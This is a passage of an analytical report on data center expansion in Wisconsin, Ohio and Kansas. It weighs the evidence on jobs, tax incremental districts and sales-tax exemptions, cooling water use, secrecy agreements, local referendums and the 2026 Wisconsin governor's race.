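In Wisconsin, We Energies and some prospective customers asked for weaker credit requirements after the April decision. The commission refused, and a subsidiary of Oracle, another of the seven, sued. The pledge doesn't cover collateral, so the lawsuit doesn't violate it. But without collateral, other customers would have little protection if a company that had promised to pay for 15 years ran out of money after five.

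## Jobs, local taxes and water

A new data center may raise other customers' electricity bills, so a community has reason to ask what it would get in return. Build American AI was betting on jobs, lower taxes and an industrial revival, according to Axios. Its standards for states also cover water.

### Construction, permanent and supplier jobs

Building a data center takes far more workers than running one. Guo and Seshadri report that Microsoft employed more than 3,000 workers at the peak of its first phase in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Nearly 550 people, including contractors, work at the finished site.

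Data centers also create jobs at their suppliers. Three Wisconsin manufacturers of power equipment, generators and cooling systems have reported at least $1.6 billion in data center orders and backlog. But they sell to projects across the country, so they would lose little work if a Wisconsin town refused a data center, and a town that accepts one may get none of the factory jobs.

The largest job estimates usually come from input-output models, which *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes. Such a model starts with the jobs in construction and operations, then adds jobs at suppliers and jobs created when all these workers spend their wages. Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, objects that the result is a gross figure. The model counts every data center job as new to the region, even if the person who fills it leaves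 another local employer.

In Racine County, which includes Mount Pleasant, construction employment rose 17.4% in the two years to the third quarter of 2025, compared with 7.1% statewide, but total employment fell slightly. It might have fallen further without Microsoft, so researchers need to compare the county with similar places to estimate the company's effect.

### What the employment studies found

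Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes a study by the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright. They assembled records of about 1,500 data centers and compared places that got one with the locations of 52 projects that companies announced and then cancelled. Developers choose sites with cheap land, available power and recent growth, so a place that nearly got a data center is a better comparison than an average county.

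Over the first decade, employment rose 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. Both industries are small in most counties, so these increases amounted to only about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose 2 to 5%.

An earlier version of the research found larger gains. In May 2026, Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, used about 770 data centers and compared each host county with a weighted mix of counties that had never had a large one. They estimated about 4,400 extra private-sector jobs in the median host county, including 500 in the information sector, and a 3% rise in wages. The newer estimate of 100 to 200 jobs appears to cover only data processing and telecommunications. Those industries are part of the information sector, so the fairer comparison is with the earlier 500 jobs, and the newer estimate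 is still less than half of that.

Yue and Zeng (2026) are more optimistic. In *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, they tracked employment in counties before and after their first data center opened, and compared it with employment in similar counties that had none. Employment rose about 0.9% in the first three years and about 3.5% in the longer term. The gain was 4.1% in metropolitan counties but negligible in less populous ones. Yue and Zeng think cities benefit more because they already have the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers that a data center needs.

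Their method may credit data centers with growth that was already under way. To avoid this, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, used old differences in how easily counties could connect to long-distance fiber-optic cable. Those differences influenced where companies later built data centers but did not predict how the counties' economies were doing beforehand. The researchers too found lasting gains in employment, along with higher wages and house prices.

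Hicks studied Texas counties from 2000 to 2024 and found no significant net gain in information-sector jobs. However, each new data center added about 195 jobs in nonresidential building construction.

These studies suggest that data centers bring modest local gains, with the best prospects in or near a city. They give little reason to expect a jobs boom in a rural county. Even where employment rises, higher house prices can hurt renters.

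### Beaver Dam and jobs that "are not temporary"

Meta is investing over $1 billion in a data center in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, that it says will support more than 100 operating jobs and, at the peak of construction, over 1,000 skilled trade workers (Meta, 2025). That is about $10 million of investment per permanent job. In Illinois, companies in the state's incentive program have committed about $10.7 billion and promised 731 jobs, or nearly $15 million per job.

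The ratio mostly reflects how much equipment a data center contains. Meta, not the town, is paying the $1 billion, so the ratio does not show whether Beaver Dam gains. A factory that cost the same and employed 1,000 people would provide more work but might also bring more traffic and schoolchildren. A town would learn more from the public money it gives up per job, the number of jobs that go to residents, and the taxes it can keep.

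Build American AI wrote that builders' jobs "are not temporary", which Ecarma disputes. The answer depends partly on how long the work at each site lasts. Alvarez and colleagues found that the construction gains were stronger in the short term. But Port Washington's campus could take seven years to build, and Wisconsin's economic development chief expected Microsoft to keep needing electricians and engineers as it upgrades its equipment.

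Guo and Seshadri assume that $1 billion of data center investment creates 600 job-years of construction work, where a job-year is one person employed for a year. A hundred permanent workers would do the same amount of work in six years.

Some promises of permanent jobs look too high, however. In its fact sheet *Port Washington data center project* (2025), the City of Port Washington promised more than 1,000 long-term jobs at the campus there. But Guo and Seshadri cite a projection that data center employment in all of Wisconsin will rise by only 783, from 360 in 2024 to 1,143 in 2029. The city may be counting contractors whom the projection leaves out, or jobs it expects after 2029.

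A town can expect a large data center to bring a few years of construction work, then about a hundred to several hundred permanent jobs.

### How the tax breaks work

Most states exempt data centers from sales tax. Wisconsin's state rate is 5%, but a company with a certified project pays nothing on its servers, cooling systems, substations or electricity. To qualify, it must invest $50 million to $150 million, depending on the county's population, according to WPR's *Local leaders see data centers as revenue boon*. The company does not have to create any jobs. The exemption saves $50 million on $1 billion of equipment, and saves money again each time the company replaces its servers, typically every three to five years.

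A property-tax abatement is a local agreement to tax only part of a project's value, or none of it, for a number of years. In August 2025, commissioners in Carson County, Texas, approved a "reinvestment zone" in which the developer Fermi America can apply for abatements, according to the *Amarillo Fermi Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025) by the campaign group MediaJustice.

In a Wisconsin tax increment district, the developer still pays its property tax, but most of the money goes into a separate fund. The city records the site's value before construction. Taxes on that base value go to the city, county and schools as usual. Taxes on any value added later, called the increment, go into the fund to pay for the project's pipes, roads or power equipment. When the fund has covered those costs, the district closes and all the tax goes to the city, county and schools.

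### Port Washington's tax district

Vantage Data Centers is building the Port Washington campus for OpenAI and Oracle. The City of Port Washington's *Tax Incremental District No. 5 Project Plan* (2025) assumes that Vantage will add $2.1 billion of taxable value in two phases by 2032. At the current tax rate of $14.51 per $1,000, the completed campus would generate $30.7 million a year in tax on that added value. The table shows how the plan would use the money.

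| Taxes on the added value, 2028 to 2047 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Repay Vantage for water and sewer works | $175 million |
| Repay Vantage for an electrical substation | $91 million |
| Pay Vantage 7% interest | $188 million |
| Fees, administration and payments to the neighboring town | $5 million |
| Left after all costs | $83 million |
| **Total** | **$542 million** |

Vantage would pay for the works first and then recover the cost from its own taxes. The city expects this to take until 2045. By then, the fund would have received about $180 million that would otherwise have gone to the city and $232 million that would have gone to the school district. After the tax district closed, the city would receive about $11.5 million a year and the schools $14.8 million.

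Whether the public gives up that money depends on what Vantage would have done without the district. The city concluded that the project would not happen, or not on the terms the city wanted, and noted that Vantage was considering other sites. Opponents suing to cancel the district argue in their *Amended Complaint* (2026) that the project needs no subsidy and call the payments a gift of public funds. If they are right, taxpayers are in effect buying Vantage a substation, which is hard to reconcile with Build American AI's standard that developers pay their share.

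Residents would see some benefit sooner. Vantage's land purchases should raise the site's base value from under $10 million to about $120 million, and taxes on the base value do not go into the fund. The city expects this to bring in $650,000 a year starting in 2027, according to the City of Port Washington's *Port Washington Common Council Approves Development Agreement for New Data Center Campus* (2025). That would be enough to cut the tax on a $350,000 home by $170 if spending does not rise. The city would also get water and sewer improvements, some of which it says it needed anyway.

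The mayor, Ted Neitzke, promised much more. Ozaukee Press' *$175M TIF district to help finance data center* reported his estimate that homeowners' share of the city's tax burden would fall from 80% to 25% by 2035. Their bills would not necessarily fall, because most of the data center's taxes would still be going into the fund that year.

### Who loses if the project falls short

The forecast depends on a second phase that the plan labels "potential future development". In August 2025 the city said building on the northern part of the site was not under consideration. With only the first phase, an investment of at least $8 billion would add $1.1 billion of taxable value, partly because Wisconsin does not tax all of the investment as property. The campus would pay $16.5 million a year on its added value instead of $30.7 million. If the city also never built the second phase's pipes, the fund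 could still repay Vantage by about 2044, but the yearly gain afterwards would be little more than half what it would be with both phases.

Vantage would bear most of the loss in a worse outcome, because the city owes it nothing beyond the taxes in the fund. If Vantage stopped after the first phase and the buildings then lost half their taxable value, the fund would receive about $8.2 million a year. That is less than the $9.9 million in interest on the $141 million Vantage would be owed at the end of 2030, so Vantage would never recover its full costs. The city and schools would lose no borrowed money, but they would not receive most of the tax until the district reached its 20-year limit, and the city would have a larger water system to maintain.

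Taxpayers face a greater risk when a government borrows the money itself. Local governments in Mount Pleasant borrowed for the electronics company Foxconn, which never built its factory at the promised scale. Microsoft later took over the site and agreed to pay the village up to $15 million if it did not create $1.4 billion of property value by 2028. In 2025 WPR reported that Beaver Dam also planned to issue bonds, including up to $100 million for development costs, while the local development corporation said the project needed no city borrowing.

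A guarantee can cover more of the shortfall. According to Civic Media (2026), the developer QTS had agreed to pay property taxes on a value of at least $1.2 billion for 15 years for its abandoned project in DeForest, whatever the buildings were worth. The guarantee protected the village's revenue but not that of the other local governments.

Even a good contract leaves a town dependent on one taxpayer. Prescott Balch, a retired technology executive who helped defeat a Microsoft project in Caledonia, said in The Daily Yonder's *Rural Wisconsin has become a hotspot for data centers* that no investment adviser would be allowed to put all of a client's money into a single investment like this.

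### Quincy's gains and Virginia's losses

Supporters' favorite example is Quincy, Washington, a town of about 8,500 people. The investor Gavin Baker says data centers make up more than half of its property-tax base. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump aide who leads a group promoting data centers, puts their share of property taxes at 57%. In *Can Trump Save Public Perception of Data Centers?* (Mitchell, 2026), Budowich says the money helped build a hospital, a high school, a library and an aquatic center, and that poverty fell from 29% to 6%.

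The new buildings support this case better than the fall in poverty does, because a small town with one or two very large taxpayers can afford more. Data centers employ too few people to explain that fall by themselves, and Budowich gave no dates or comparison with nearby towns. Port Washington and Beaver Dam will also wait longer than Quincy for their tax money. Meta's taxes in Beaver Dam could reach $20 million a year, close to the city's $24 million operating budget, but they will go into a tax district for 20 years, according to Daily Dodge's *Estimated Meta Tax Benefit to Beaver Dam Doubles*.

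Critics can point to Virginia, which in 2008 expected its sales-tax exemption for data centers to cost about $1.5 million a year, Guo and Seshadri report. In the 2025 fiscal year it cost $1.6 billion. Wisconsin estimates that its exemption for four projects will cost the state $1.5 billion during construction and then $369 million a year (Kertscher, 2026, *Wisconsin's data center tax break costs state more than $2 billion*). If those projects employ about 1,650 people, based on the figures for Port Washington, Mount Pleasant's first phase and Beaver Dam, the annual cost would be over $220,000 per permanent job. Later phases at Mount Pleasant would add jobs and lower that figure.

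Wisconsin's estimates do not support Baker's claim that property taxes can outweigh the lost sales tax. Microsoft could eventually pay $76 million a year in property tax in Mount Pleasant, while the campuses in Port Washington and Beaver Dam would generate about $31 million and $20 million. The total, $127 million, is roughly a third of the sales tax exemption's yearly cost. The claim may hold in states that tax more of a data center's equipment as property.

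Defenders reply that Wisconsin could never have collected the $369 million. Ross Milton, an economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Kertscher that the data centers probably would not have come without such incentives. Badger Institute's *Sales tax exemption isn’t a subsidy* questions whether the equipment should be taxed at all, since companies pass such taxes on to customers through prices. Guo and Seshadri accept that principle but say it justifies exempting all businesses, not just data centers.

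The Brookings research gives some reason to doubt Milton's view. Incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment in counties with data centers run by the largest technology companies, and those companies choose sites more for power, land and fiber than for incentives. But 38 states offer tax breaks for data centers, so a state that ended its own could still lose a project to a neighbor with equally good sites.

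Property taxes give a town a good reason to accept a data center, provided the town keeps enough of the revenue and does not borrow money based on a developer's promise. The case for state tax exemptions is much weaker. States may be giving up billions of dollars mainly because other states do the same.

### How much water cooling takes

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Evaporative cooling uses about 390 gallons of water to remove each megawatt-hour of that heat. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power and cooled entirely by evaporation would therefore lose about 940,000 gallons a day.

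A closed loop reuses its water, but the heat from that water still has to be released outside the building. Dry coolers work like a car's radiator: fans blow air across the pipes, and almost no water evaporates. But an operator can also connect a closed loop to an evaporative tower, so a data center described as "closed loop" in an ad or a permit may still use a lot of water.

Port Washington's campus will use dry coolers. The city expects it to need up to 22,000 gallons of water on a peak day, and compares its use with that of about 65 homes. Meta says its Beaver Dam data center will need no water for cooling once it is running.

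Dry cooling usually uses more electricity, especially in hot weather, when the grid is often under the most strain. Power plants also use water. A gas plant with a cooling tower typically evaporates about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, and a coal or nuclear plant with a cooling tower evaporates about 600 to 700. Wind and solar power use almost none. The table compares the two cooling methods for a campus the size of Port Washington's, assuming that it runs at full power on electricity from gas and that dry cooling raises its electricity use by 10%.

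| | Evaporative cooling | Closed loop with dry coolers |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1,300 MW | 1,430 MW |
| Water used on site per day | 12.2 million gallons | Up to 22,000 gallons |
| Water used at power plants per day | 6.2 million gallons | 6.9 million gallons |
| Total water per day | 18.4 million gallons | 6.9 million gallons |

In this example, dry cooling cuts total water use by more than 60% but takes another 130 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 homes by EPRI's measure. Port Washington's actual totals should be lower, because the campus will not always run at full power and much of its electricity is supposed to come from wind and solar. But the city's figure of 22,000 gallons leaves out the water used by the power plants, which may be far more than the campus itself uses.

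### The national water figures

Both sides prefer national figures that suit their case. America First Policy Institute's *The Data Center Water Use Hoax* says US data centers account for less than 0.5% of the country's freshwater use. Food & Water Watch's *Trump’s AI Plan Threatens Water, Energy and Economic Security in America* says cooling AI servers could take 720 billion gallons of water a year by 2028.

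The two figures are closer than they appear. Food & Water Watch's 720 billion gallons would be about 0.7% of the roughly 100 trillion gallons of fresh water the US withdraws each year. That total is also too high to be only water evaporated for cooling. The group expects AI to use 300 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028, and removing the heat from all that electricity by evaporation would take about 117 billion gallons. The rest would have to be water used at power plants, or water that cooling systems take in and later return.

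Data centers can strain the water supply of a town with limited wells even though their share of national water use is small. Alvarez and colleagues found that withdrawals for public water supplies rose and stayed higher in counties with data centers, though some of the additional water may have gone to new residents and businesses.

A data center's effect on the local water supply depends on its cooling design and the size of that supply. Not every data center will drain the supply, but water use is not always trivial. A town can control the cooling design by writing a daily limit in gallons into its agreement with the developer. Build American AI's water standard, as announced, included no such limit.

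## The dispute in Wisconsin

Wisconsin has few data centers but several very large projects. In late 2025 it had 27 in operation or under construction, compared with 93 in Illinois and 439 in Virginia, according to Aterio, a tracking firm cited in Milwaukee Magazine's *Sparks Fly As Big Data Centers Come to Small-Town Wisconsin*. By January 2026 companies were building or proposing seven major data centers in the state, together worth more than $57 billion. An eighth project, in Caledonia, had already failed.

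### Caledonia

Microsoft wanted to build a data center on 244 acres of farmland in Caledonia, a village of about 25,000 people in Racine County. Local officials would not name the company at first, and residents waited six months to learn it was Microsoft. Chris Atkinson, a resident who works in IT, built a website called Stop Project Nova, and neighbors knocked on doors and put up yard signs with a code linking to it. In September 2025 crowds overflowed the village's public meetings, where nearly everyone who spoke opposed the project, and Microsoft withdrew within days.

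Residents of Caledonia had reason to distrust a large company's forecasts because people in nearby Mount Pleasant had given up their homes for a Foxconn factory that never opened as promised. They also had time to organize, since the village had not yet approved anything. Prescott Balch, a retired executive who helped lead the opposition, told the PBS NewsHour that residents had organized around arguments that persuaded both Microsoft and the village board. He said he had made a good living using data centers and would be a hypocrite to oppose all of them.

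Four months after giving up the site, Microsoft announced 15 more data centers, worth $13 billion, in Mount Pleasant. The residents of Caledonia may have affected where Microsoft built more than how much it built.

Atkinson and his neighbors went on to advise opponents in Beaver Dam, Janesville, Mount Pleasant and Port Washington. Their advice would explain why campaigns in different Wisconsin towns resembled each other, even if the "foreign adversaries" in Build American AI's posts had no involvement.

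### Port Washington

Vantage is building a $15 billion data center campus in Port Washington for OpenAI and Oracle. State and regional officials had first approached Mayor Ted Neitzke about a semiconductor factory that would have employed roughly 2,000 people. When that deal fell through, one of the parties suggested a data center instead. Neitzke visited a Vantage site in Virginia and found only a few hundred employees, but he told Milwaukee Magazine, "As soon as I walked in, I was sold." He believed that Wisconsin could no longer attract major manufacturing and that the city's only other way to grow was by adding houses.

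The city discussed the project at about a dozen public meetings. Opponents challenged its figures, especially on water. The environmental group Clean Wisconsin said the campus would require 54 million gallons a day, while the city expected 22,000 at most. Clean Wisconsin's estimate included water used at power plants, but it assumed that the project would draw 3.5 gigawatts, roughly three times its planned size. The estimate also implies about as much water use per megawatt-hour as at coal and nuclear plants, although renewable sources would supply 70% of the campus's energy, according to early reports.

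Police arrested three people at a council meeting in December 2025, and later that month residents began trying to recall Neitzke. In April 2026, about two-thirds of voters approved a measure giving residents more power over the incentives the city offers developers, but the council had approved its agreement with Vantage long before. Seymour (2026) reported in *Wisconsin's economy, environment and fight over data centers* that in August crews were working around the clock on the 672-acre site.

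Opponents of the data center in Port Washington had as much public support as those in Caledonia, but their April ballot measure came too late to stop the project's first phase. The measure could still matter if a developer asks for new incentives. Opponents have also gone to court to cancel the project's tax district, while the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce and other business groups have sued the city to block the measure.

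### The secrecy agreements

Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* examined the seven major projects and found that officials in four of the communities had signed nondisclosure agreements, which bar them from revealing what a developer tells them. The table shows what later happened to each project.

| Place | Developer | Value | Secrecy agreement | Outcome |
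|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Pleasant | Microsoft | $20 billion | None | First phase open, more planned |
| Port Washington | Vantage | $15 billion | None | Under construction |
| DeForest | QTS | $12 billion | None | QTS withdrew |
| Janesville | Viridian | $8 billion | September 2025 | Council ended its agreement with Viridian |
| Menomonie | Balloonist LLC, a shell company | $1.6 billion | February 2024 | Mayor put it on hold |
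| Beaver Dam | Meta | $1 billion | December 2023 | Under construction |
| Kenosha | Microsoft | Not announced | May 2024 | City annexed the land |

In Beaver Dam, the local development corporation signed a nondisclosure agreement with Balloonist LLC, a shell company, that barred it from disclosing even "the existence of the project". The agreement did not mention Meta or a data center. In July 2024 the city council voted 12 to 0 for a preliminary agreement with a second shell company, and in November it created a tax increment district for the project. Neither meeting's agenda mentioned a data center. The public first heard of one in February 2025, and Meta confirmed its involvement that December.

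Two months after Menomonie signed its agreement, the city council changed the zoning definition of "warehousing" to include data centers. Residents learned of the $1.6 billion proposal more than a year later. The mayor then put it on hold, and in January 2026 the council reversed the zoning change.

Officials can also keep a project quiet without signing anything. In DeForest, village staff were discussing strategy with QTS and the utility Alliant by March 2025, seven months before they announced the proposal.

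Tricia Braun, then executive director of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, an industry group, defended early confidentiality, saying companies do not want competitors to know where they plan to invest. That is a reasonable argument for private talks, but not for hiding the subject of a public vote. Braun herself said that officials should tell the public once a proposal is ready for elected officials to consider. Beaver Dam's council did not do so when it created the tax district. Trent Campbell, who leads the development corporation there, replied that nobody knew for months whether the project would happen and the city had been as transparent as it could.

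Of the four places that signed an agreement of this kind, Beaver Dam is getting its data center, while Janesville and Menomonie stopped theirs, so the agreements did not determine which projects survived. Opponents in Wisconsin have often won, but construction had not begun on any of the projects they stopped. The three stopped or stalled projects were worth about $22 billion, and the three going ahead are worth about $36 billion.

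A Republican bill in the state legislature would have banned agreements that hide a data center from the public, but let companies protect trade secrets. It passed a Senate committee but never got a hearing in the Assembly, according to the newsletter wisconsindata's *Data dispatch, for the week ending March 27, 2026* (2026). Wisconsin Manufacturers and Commerce opposed the bill, and the Data Center Coalition said it supported transparency but not "a blanket ban". Microsoft said in March that it would stop using such agreements.

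In February 2025, the administrator of the town of Beloit signed an agreement with a company linked to Meta. Phil Gorman, a county supervisor whose district includes the site, learned about the project from the news 13 months later. He proposed barring county employees from signing more such agreements, but a committee voted against recommending his resolution. Another supervisor, Chris Cullen, argued that "transparency is overrated" and that officials do their hard thinking in private.

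### Janesville

Janesville had a stronger reason than most towns to want a data center. General Motors once employed 7,000 people at its plant there, which it idled in 2008. The 250-acre site is contaminated, and nobody had been willing to pay the roughly $30 million needed to clean it up. Viridian Acquisitions, a Colorado developer, offered to buy and clean the land and build an $8 billion campus. It promised at least 13,000 construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones.

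The site is also in the middle of a residential area. Ray Jewell, a pastor who lives less than a mile away and whose father worked at the plant for 30 years, worried about water, noise, light and electricity prices. He said he did not oppose development but wanted it to be "reasonable" and thought out. In spring 2026 voters elected two opponents of the project to the city council, which promptly ended its agreement with Viridian. The local chamber of commerce also withdrew its support. Viridian told the NewsHour in July that it hoped to revive the plan.

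On 3 November, Janesville voters approved a measure requiring a citywide referendum on any development plan for the site worth more than $450 million. It won 62.82% of the vote, according to unofficial results in Schulz (2026), *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*. Cathy Erdman, who campaigned for the measure, said residents had felt the city was slow to respond to their concerns about the data center.

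Business groups said the requirement would drive investment elsewhere. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce said that almost no other US community requires a referendum on land development and that companies would avoid the uncertainty. The $450 million threshold partly addresses this objection. Viridian's campus would have cost almost 18 times that much, while most housing projects and ordinary factories cost far less. But a referendum could deter a very large manufacturer, and the city would still have to find someone to pay for the cleanup.

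Janesville's measure may also face a legal challenge. City officials warned in March that the vote could cause legal problems, and the association had already gone to court over Port Washington's measure. But Port Washington's measure concerns public incentives, which a city can choose not to offer, while Janesville's gives voters control over a particular property.

In an August advisory referendum, 87% of voters in Wrightstown, a village in northeast Wisconsin, opposed data centers. There was no formal project yet, but residents had learned that local leaders had held preliminary talks with a developer.

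### The governor's race

The Democratic primary on 11 August offered voters a choice between stopping construction and regulating it. Francesca Hong, a state representative from Madison, had co-sponsored a bill for a moratorium on hyperscale data centers until the state adopted a long list of measures. These included a planning authority, advance approval by local voters, a requirement that the centers run entirely on renewable energy, and an end to the tax breaks. The bill never got a hearing. Hong lost the primary to David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, by fewer than 4,000 votes.

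In November 2025, Crowley told a candidate forum that Wisconsin could become an AI and data hub for "the entire globe". By early summer, he was emphasizing limits instead, according to *Wisconsin GOP Candidate Is Exploiting the Data Center Backlash* (Baram, 2026). He said local communities should have an absolute veto over data centers, and that developers should use renewable energy and union labor and pay for all the grid improvements they need.

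His Republican opponent, Tom Tiffany, changed his position more. In January 2026 Tiffany called data centers "exciting new technology" and voted in Congress for a bill to speed their construction. On 4 April he responded to a video about tax exemptions and a proposed 14% increase in We Energies' prices by promising to end state subsidies for data centers (Beecher Local, *Tiffany vows to end subsidies for data centers in Wisconsin*, 2026). Within a week of the Democratic primary, he was running advertisements against "Data Center David Crowley", though he still did not support a complete ban on data centers.

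Tiffany's campaign posted a clip of Crowley's "hub" remark and part of an interview in which Crowley named data centers as a difference between himself and Hong. The campaign cut the interview off before he explained that she wanted a broad moratorium and he did not. Crowley's campaign replied that Tiffany had cast "the deciding vote" for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The House had passed the bill containing that ban by a single vote, so the charge applies equally to every member who voted for it. *Have David Crowley and Tom Tiffany both expressed support for data centers?* (Kertscher, 2026) concluded that both had.

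Advertisers had begun using the issue before Tiffany did. Ads in the governor's race that mentioned data centers cost more than $1.7 million before the primary, about 10% of all ad spending in the race, according to AdImpact figures in NOTUS's *Data Centers Are Defining the Wisconsin Governor's Race*. Two political committees supporting Crowley paid for about $1.6 million of that, and some of their ads promised he would "crack down on AI data centers". Tiffany was attacking Crowley as a friend of the industry even though Crowley's allies had spent far more than anyone else on criticizing it.

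### Why the building trades support data centers

Tiffany's ad also claimed that "the people building them" were funding Crowley's campaign. This was literally true, but the builders were construction workers, not technology companies. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers and the Wisconsin Pipe Trades Association each gave Crowley $86,000, and unions representing carpenters, steamfitters and operating engineers each gave at least $10,000, according to *Amid Data Center Attack Ads, Crowley Balances Union Support, Public Opinion* (van Wagtendonk, 2026). Tiffany himself had received $5,000 from Robert Marchant, the Data Center Coalition's lobbyist, the Wisconsin Examiner reported.

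Building-trade unions support data centers because their members wire, plumb and assemble them. Emily Pritzkow, who heads the Wisconsin Building Trades Council, called this "the work that builds the middle class". A statewide moratorium would stop all new projects, while a local veto would only move the work to other communities, as long as some approved it. The unions would therefore lose little work under Crowley's policy, and his requirement to use union labor would help them win work from nonunion contractors.

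Other unions are less enthusiastic. Anne Lofaso, a labor law expert at the University of Cincinnati, said many unions fear that the AI running in the data centers will eventually take their members' jobs. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, has tried to accommodate both sides by calling for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs.

Garrik Harwick, an electricians' union official in Janesville, spoke of a local plumber who might get work from the project and whose children go to school with everyone else's. Local advocates like Harwick are more persuasive than a nonprofit that does not name its donors. But even in Janesville, where the union and, at first, the chamber of commerce supported the project, local advocates did not persuade enough voters.

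### What the Marquette polls found

Marquette Law School, which runs the state's best-known poll, asked Wisconsin voters whether the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. In October 2025, 55% said they did, and by July 2026 more than three-quarters said so. But only 5% of voters in the July poll named data centers as their most important issue, while 42% named inflation and the cost of living.

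These results are compatible because the questions measure different things. The first asks only for an opinion on data centers, so a person who has thought about them only briefly can still answer that they do more harm than good. The second asks voters to choose one issue over all others. A voter who dislikes data centers but is struggling to pay rent will probably choose the cost of living, and so will someone who dislikes data centers because they might raise electricity bills. The 5% figure therefore leaves out many people who care about data centers as part of a larger worry.

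An issue can also matter in an election when few people rank it first. About 2.7 million people voted for governor in 2022, and 5% of them is more than 130,000. If those voters saw a clear difference between the candidates, they could decide a close race. Charles Franklin, who directs the poll, doubted that they would see one, since both candidates were calling for regulation. He told Seymour that broad but shallow opposition gives candidates a reason to express some disapproval and stay vague. Much of what Crowley and Tiffany did fits that description.

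An August poll by the League of American Workers, an advocacy group, had similar results. It found that 66% of Wisconsin voters had an unfavorable view of data centers and 79% wanted the companies to compensate communities, according to Bluey (2026) in *Data Center Backlash Upends Swing State Governor's Race*. The two polls asked different questions, so the 66% does not mean that opposition had fallen since July.

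Wisconsin was a difficult state for Build American AI's campaign because opposition to data centers had grown by more than 20 percentage points in the nine months before July. Franklin found no group in the state that really favored them. He also found that fear of AI contributed substantially to the opposition, and ads about winning the AI race could increase that fear.

### The result and the campaign's part in it

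Crowley won on 3 November. With about 65% of the vote counted, he led by 54.8% to 45.2%, and Tiffany conceded that night (Ross 2026, *Crowley beats Tiffany to become first Black governor in Wisconsin history*). The "Data Center David" ads did not win Tiffany the election, even though his side had vastly outspent Crowley's. But the result does not show that voters favored data centers, since Crowley had promised to restrict them and Janesville's voters approved their referendum on the same day.

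Build American AI's share of the advertising in Wisconsin is unknown. The group has published no budget for the state, and the $1.7 million that AdImpact counted predates the campaign's announcement. Building the Future had put all its reported federal spending into South Carolina. Other advocates were making the same case in Wisconsin, which makes the group's effect even harder to isolate. Marchant was traveling the state for the Data Center Coalition, telling people that new data centers were "paying their own way" on power, and Vantage was advertising its own project.

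The platform of Crowley, who won the election for governor, looks much like the group's four standards. Both would protect the environment, let communities decide and make developers pay. Crowley takes office in January 2027, as the legislature begins the session the group said it was preparing for. Two bills on data centers failed in the previous legislature. The Assembly passed a Republican bill in January 2026 that would have required closed-loop cooling, annual reports on water use and protection for other electricity customers, but the Senate never held a final vote on it. A Democratic bill with labor standards and renewable energy requirements did not get out of committee.

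The promise about electricity costs may be easier to keep. The Public Service Commission already makes large customers of We Energies pay for the power plants built for them, and Crowley could ask legislators to apply similar rules to other utilities. The commission expects the state's peak demand to rise from 14.2 gigawatts in 2026 to more than 20 by 2032, and three large data centers account for about 72% of the increase, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026).

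The local veto will be harder to write into law because Wisconsin cities and villages can annex land for a data center from a neighboring town. If only the city or village that wants the land holds the veto, the town's residents will not have one. Kenosha annexed 240 acres of the town of Paris for a data center, and DeForest considered annexing 1,600 acres of the town of Vienna. Shawn Haney, who led opponents of the DeForest project, lived in Vienna and so could not vote for the village board that would decide on it.

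## The disputes in Ohio and Kansas

Ohio has about 200 data centers, the fifth-highest number of any state, according to an Ohio Consumers' Counsel count reported by Fine Day Radio. Ohioans were therefore arguing about an industry that was already large. Kansas has at least 37 data centers, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Data Centers—Overview of State Policies and Regulatory Considerations* (2026), and the disputes there were mostly about unbuilt projects.

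### Ohio's largest projects

OpenAI's planned data center in central Ohio is one of several large projects in the state. The biggest is at a former uranium enrichment plant in Piketon, in southern Ohio. Federal officials announced in 2026 that the site would have 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, more than four times what Microsoft plans at Fairwater in Wisconsin. By EPRI's measure, 10 gigawatts is as much power as 8 million average homes use, far more homes than Ohio has.

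The plan includes up to 10 gigawatts of new power plants, 9.2 of them fueled by gas, and $33.3 billion of Japanese financing for the gas plants. The Japanese investment firm SoftBank and AEP Ohio would build the power system and spend $4.2 billion on the grid, which the companies say will not raise other customers' bills. The campus should add little to the shortage in PJM's auctions as long as the power plants start running no later than the computers.

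SoftBank is also working with OpenAI and Oracle on Stargate, a program that could spend $500 billion on US data centers. The three companies have said that one Stargate site will be in the Midwest, so OpenAI may use Piketon as well as its site in central Ohio.

### The petition for a constitutional ban

Days before the Piketon announcement, a group of rural Ohioans called Conserve Ohio submitted a petition to amend the state constitution. The amendment would ban the construction of any data center with a peak load above 25 megawatts, according to News and Sentinel's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* (2026). AEP Ohio's data center tariff uses the same threshold. A hospital or a bank could still build a small data center for its own records. But the amendment would stop nearly all the construction that AI companies want, because new data centers typically need at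 least 100 megawatts.

Conserve Ohio needed 413,000 valid signatures to reach the November 2026 ballot. It fell short and now hopes to qualify for 2027, The Vindicator reported in June (*Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures*, 2026). Volunteers were still collecting signatures that month, and *'We're on a mission'* (Harasimowicz, 2026) covered one of them in Clermont County on the day four technology companies answered state lawmakers' questions about their Ohio data centers. In July, *Everyday Americans are fighting to take down data centers* (Tandanpolie, 2026) described the campaign as gaining momentum, even though it had already missed the 2026 ballot.

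The 2027 attempt to put a ban on big data centers on Ohio's ballot will be harder because it will need more signatures. Ohio requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Record turnout in November 2026 raised that requirement above the one set by the 2022 election, according to *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026).

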